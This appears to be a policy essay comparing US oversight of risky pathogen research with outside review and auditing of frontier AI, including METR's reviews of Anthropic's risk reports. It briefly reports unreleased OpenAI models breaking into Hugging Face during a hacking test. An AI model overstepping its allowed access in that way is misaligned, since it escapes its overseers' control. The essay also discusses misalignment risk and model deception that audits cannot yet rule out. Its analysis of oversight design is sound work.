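In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) praised the policy's "independent, top-down assessments". Scientists were less sure what it would do. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, told *Science* that the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall, who had been cautiously optimistic about the Biden administration's rules two years earlier, thought the new policy's purpose was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease.

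The American Society for Microbiology, which had welcomed the NSABB's proposals in 2023, also objected, warning that shutting down research in the broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

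Lipsitch's uncertainty seems right to me-too-broad and too-narrow readings alike fit the text.

 

Officials who take "substantial risk" to mean a probable outcome would ban little beyond experiments that aim at a listed outcome, while those who take it to mean any serious possibility could stop a lot of ordinary virology. Agency guidance and the panel's first decisions will matter more than the policy's text.

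The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the ITPRB, until October 18, 2026, and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, until November 17. Another passage allows departments 180 days for implementation guidance, which runs to mid-January 2027. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed neither a panel nor detailed guidance. By mid-November, about a month after the ITPRB's deadline, there was still no public sign of it. There was no sign of the guidance either, but it was only just due, so its absence is weak evidence of a delay.

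A delay holds up researchers' work. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects that NIH flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both the guidance and the review system exist. Some have been on hold since mid-2025. The pause also covers any flagged project that the panel would have cleared.

### Stronger designs

The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would create a much more independent reviewer, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, which would be an independent agency within the executive branch. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025, and Representative Morgan Griffith introduced a companion bill in the House.

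Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), the president would appoint the board's nine members: an executive director, subject to Senate confirmation, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. All but the executive director would have to come from outside government, and no one who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join. The president could remove members only for causes such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Taking part in high-risk research would count as a potential conflict of interest, which the Office of Government Ethics would examine.

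The board would decide by majority vote, within 120 days, whether an agency could fund a high-risk project, and its decision would bind the agency. It could also set minimum safety and security conditions. Each agency would assign an employee to help with reviews, but these employees could not vote or try to influence decisions on their own agency's research.

The bill would also require applicants to declare under penalty of perjury whether their work was high-risk. Agencies would have to notify the board at least 30 days before making *any* life-science award, and the board would have the final say on what counted as high-risk. These rules would make it hard for an agency to keep a project from reviewers, but they would also create a great deal of paperwork for a board with at most 25 additional staff. The board would publish an annual report on its determinations, according to *Dr. Rand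 Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2025).

The U.S. Senate's homeland security committee approved the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) by 11 votes to 2 on July 30, 2025, and the bill went onto the Senate calendar that September. AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, a tracker consulted in May 2026, listed no later action. The House version was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. Unless Congress passes the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

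Others want a permanent national authority with a wider role. Snyder and colleagues proposed one in January 2025. Robert Kadlec, a co-author, had headed ASPR when it coordinated the first P3CO reviews, so supporters of an independent body now include someone who ran the old system. GAO has long recommended a different kind of body, a single federal entity that would evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories and work out their combined risk, including the risk from private research. Such an entity could notice when many individually acceptable projects together pose a worrying risk, which a panel reviewing one proposal at a time would probably miss. It would not by itself decide whether an experiment should go ahead.

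### Research without federal money

Since 2012, the government has controlled most of this research by attaching conditions to its grants. A university accepts the conditions when it takes the money, but they don't bind a company that takes no federal money, and a president cannot create a general ban on that company's experiments by issuing a funding policy. According to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping all DGOF research in the United States requires "additional statutory action".

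The policy uses federal funding as leverage about as far as it can. An institution with federal life-science funding must look for DGOF and potential DGOF in all its research, whoever funds it, and report what it finds to its main federal funder every year. But the government will treat those reports as proprietary where appropriate, and the policy only "strongly" encourages the institution to stop the work. Institutions with no federal funding receive the same kind of encouragement, along with a warning that ignoring it may hurt their chances of getting federal money later, which is a weak threat to a company that doesn't want any.

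No one knows how much dangerous research happens outside the federal system, partly because there is no requirement to report it. Zimmer and Mueller noted in 2024 that stagnant federal budgets had led some researchers to seek private money, and that cryptocurrency fortunes had paid for pandemic-prevention research. Nicholas Evans, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, thought that funding conditions applied to whole institutions would still constrain much of this work, because NIH funds so many of them. His argument is good for universities but much weaker for self-financed companies.

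Congress could close the gap, as it already has for select agents. Anyone in the United States who possesses one of these listed pathogens must follow federal regulations, regardless of who funds their work. A law on DGOF research would be harder to write because it would have to cover what an experiment might produce, not just the pathogens a laboratory already has. The Risky Research Review Act would leave the gap open because its board's decisions would bind only federal agencies. A privately funded laboratory could still carry out an experiment that the board had barred the government from funding.

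## Carrying the model over to frontier AI, 2019 to 2026

Much like that privately funded laboratory, the main developers of frontier AI don't need federal grants for their work, so funding conditions don't apply to them. Several writers have still proposed borrowing from pathogen oversight, but most have drawn on biosafety rules in general and hardly any on the dispute over P3CO.

### Committees, categories and a data board

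Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, published an early design for AI review committees in 2019. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* starts from institutional biosafety committees, the local panels that review recombinant DNA research. Institutions doing AI research would set up similar committees of at least seven people, including AI experts and someone from outside the institution. The committees would sort projects into four risk groups by how much harm a system could do and whether anyone knew how to prevent or correct it. Group 2 includes autocorrect that weakens people's grammar, and group 4 includes self-replicating superintelligence. The riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee, and a public registry would list projects.

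Jordan modeled the federal tier on an NIH committee that had held public hearings on contentious DNA projects. NIH had given that committee a broader role in April 2019, six months before the paper appeared, so national public review of individual projects was already falling out of use in biology. Jordan does not discuss P3CO.

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) adapted the seven categories of dual use research of concern to language models. The category for making vaccines ineffective now covered outpacing defenses such as watermarks and fact-checking software, and the one for changing which hosts a pathogen infects covered making attacks cheap enough for more people to carry out. They also wanted independent testers to look for unintended harms and developers to publish test results alongside each model.

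They concluded that research on language models as a whole can count as DURC, which gives up the category's main advantage, its narrowness. They do cite the P3CO framework, but for the idea that developers, users and others should share responsibility, which is an odd lesson to take from a document about funding decisions. They also admit that the usual funding controls do not apply to the major developers.

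Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, come closer to the arguments over P3CO, although they deal only with new pathogen data that could be used to train a biological AI model. They would leave most biological data open and put the most dangerous kinds, such as measurements of which changes help a pandemic virus spread, under strict access controls. They have some evidence that training data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the paper's authors trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity.

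Their governance proposals start from the same complaint the P3CO critics made, that NIH both funds and oversees research. They want a "neutral arbiter", "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons", and think complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate here. Under their plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would also bind private laboratories. Scientists would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, which the P3CO critics had not emphasized.

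Researchers would still classify their own data first, so the board could miss risky projects much as the HHS panel did. Local committees would check the classifications, however. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize the phrase "reasonably anticipated" as too vague, but they use it to define four of their five levels. They want the board to replace such wording with specific virus families and quantities of data.

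The comparison has reached newspapers in a looser form. In the Washington Examiner column *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, likens laboratory leaks to an incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. He calls for a law requiring companies to report such incidents, and for the president's order on AI cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally. He rejects anything as drastic as the ban on funding gain-of-function research, and does not mention P3CO or an independent review panel.

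### What the Johns Hopkins group asked for

Inglesby does not appear to have offered the critique of P3CO as a template for AI oversight in any published text. In October 2023, Inglesby and colleagues told OSTP that it was "premature" to bring computational models under the revised pathogen rules. They said a model built for a harmless purpose might later serve a harmful one, which is hard to predict. They also worried that badly chosen rules would discourage scientists from using computer models in place of more dangerous experiments. But they expected that work yielding instructions for new ePPPs would eventually need oversight, and asked the government to set a target date for recommendations.

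Seventeen months later, three of the same authors made more specific proposals. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) asked the Trump administration to develop standard biosecurity tests for AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, could certify outside evaluators to run them. The tests would focus on abilities that could cause mass casualties, such as designing a virus that evades immunity. The three also asked for guidance extending the 2024 policy on DURC and ePPPs to computational research, in companies as well as universities.

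In 2020 Inglesby argued that people exposed to a risk deserve to see how officials judged it. The 2025 response argues mostly that outside testing would win consumers' trust, reduce companies' liability and expand the market. Its main example is companies that sell synthetic DNA and screen customers' orders. The response answered a request for comment about keeping America dominant in AI, which may explain the choice of arguments.

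Jaspreet Pannu, also of the Hopkins center, made a related request to Congress in December 2025. Speaking personally in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), Pannu asked that the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have authority to define which biological models are risky and to develop tests for use before their release. Developers could already report their safety results to the center, but no federal law required them to. Pannu also noted a gap in NIH's biosafety rules, which assume that a scientist chooses each genetic change. It is unclear at what stage a human expert should review a design proposed by an AI model.

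### Two cases from 2026

Two arrangements from 2026 show how outside review of frontier AI has worked so far. No published source seems to compare either with P3CO part by part, so the comparisons below are the author's own.

The first is a set of reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller, private version. On October 20, METR published its review of the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

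Two more documents followed on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

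The other case is the federal government's access to new models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

| | P3CO | METR reviews of Anthropic | Federal access framework |
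|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Funding agency refers a proposal | Anthropic grants access | Company offers a top model, voluntarily on paper |
| Reviewers | Unnamed HHS officials | Outside nonprofit | Federal government |
| Timing | Before the experiment | After training | Up to 30 days before release |
| Disclosure | Criteria and funded projects, but no reasoning | Conclusions and some reasoning, with key evidence redacted | Very little |
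| Power to stop | Funding agency can refuse money | None | None on paper, but considerable in practice |

Under P3CO, the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether it needed special review. Anthropic likewise judged for itself whether AI had sped up its research enough to matter under its safety policy. Its public August report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it was also the more comforting description. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress,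 because of what it expected from future models.

METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies meter AI use). Its staff would have no conflict of interest under the 2020 definition, which concerned employment. But METR can't do this work without a company's permission, and a company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, all of which gave it access and tokens.

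This has not obviously made METR lenient. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of the review, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. However, outsiders cannot tell how many assessments companies never allowed.

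The review came later than under P3CO, which required it before the experiment. METR gave its verdict on the risk from the July 15 models almost four months after that date. At the pace METR estimated, that delay equals about seven months of progress at the old speed. The federal framework's timing is better because the government can see a model before its public release. But a company may have used the model internally for some time by then, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release.

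METR's arrangement handled disclosure better than P3CO in some ways. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed-up. But METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. HHS could have published a similar table about each ePPP review without revealing anything dangerous.

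Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is harder to dispute than a biologist's fear of losing an idea to a rival. If fast AI progress is dangerous, keeping the same information secret protects both the company's lead and the public, and an outsider cannot tell which aim motivated a given redaction. In October, METR reported that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The private estimate of the research speed-up was also less reassuring than the public one. Both are reasons to want a reviewer who can see the private version, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

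METR cannot block a model's release, but the government can, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Yet in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials would not release information about how the framework works. HHS kept its panel secret but published its eight criteria. By the standards of the 2020 critics, the AI framework is worse than P3CO, because it combines real power over releases with even less explanation. Security could justify hiding the details of a test for dangerous abilities, but it is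 a much weaker reason for hiding who does the testing or what a model must do to pass.

### Where the two fields differ

A law could make up for the lack of federal grants, as it would have to for private pathogen research, but the other differences would remain under any law.

An HHS panel could ask what a proposed experiment was likely to produce, but AI developers often cannot answer the equivalent question about a model. Hopkins and colleagues observe that companies grow their models more than they design them, and cannot predict well which abilities will emerge. Virologists also complained that transmissibility was hard to forecast, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that reviewing a training plan in advance would miss a lot. Reviewers would also need to examine the trained model. This is easier than with a virus because testing a model does not require infecting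 ferrets, though the Hugging Face incident shows that tests of models can go wrong too.

P3CO was slow to review even a handful of proposals, and AI systems also keep changing after a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

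Trade secrets also matter more in frontier AI. Jordan thought a project registry could manage them, because drug companies list clinical trials publicly and still protect their proprietary information. But a trial registry contains facts such as location, duration and funding. METR had to leave out evidence that was the substance of its assessment, and a registry entry would not have replaced it.

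Finally, there are few qualified reviewers. Inglesby and Lipsitch could suggest that HHS look for experts in universities and nonprofits, but in AI even the nonprofits depend on the companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's November assessment of one question at one company took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Doing the same for every major risk at every frontier developer would take far more evaluators, and many of the people with the right skills work for the companies they would be judging.

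### Auditors instead of full disclosure

Brundage and colleagues think publication is the wrong goal for much of this evidence. They argue that many details about frontier AI are properly confidential and that most readers could not interpret them anyway. They propose something closer to financial auditing, in which outside experts see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report.

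The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access and examine the whole organization. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

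Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already do this kind of evaluation, so they have a professional interest in expanding it. The proposal still suits AI better than full publication. METR's reviews show that a reviewer with confidential access can catch things the public cannot, such as the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's estimate.

The public loses the chance to check the judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Outside experts are most useful when the evidence is that ambiguous, because they might read it differently. Publishing dissents, as the P3CO critics requested, would help, since an auditor can usually report that its team disagreed, and roughly why, without revealing the evidence. Brinsa attributes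 the estimate of a doubled pace to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it, which suggests that METR already reports some disagreement.

### A law proposed by the regulated

Voluntary audits miss any company that doesn't invite auditors in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

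The largest gaps in METR's position are that it needs permission and has no power, and the outline would fill both. Blocking a training run would also bring AI oversight closer to P3CO's timing, because the decision would come before the dangerous thing exists. The proposed wait is about long enough for one assessment like METR's, which took about 77 days.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company with a large safety staff can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can. Jordan had already listed capture by powerful interests among the known hazards of review boards. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and the government could block its training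 too. Amodei's interest in the plan justifies examining its details but isn't a reason to reject it.

The evaluators inside the companies are the part most open to capture. They work alongside a developer's staff every day and may hope to join them, so they could come to see the developer's risks as the staff do. Cooling-off periods would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. The objection would be much harder to answer if each company picked its own evaluators and cleared what they published.
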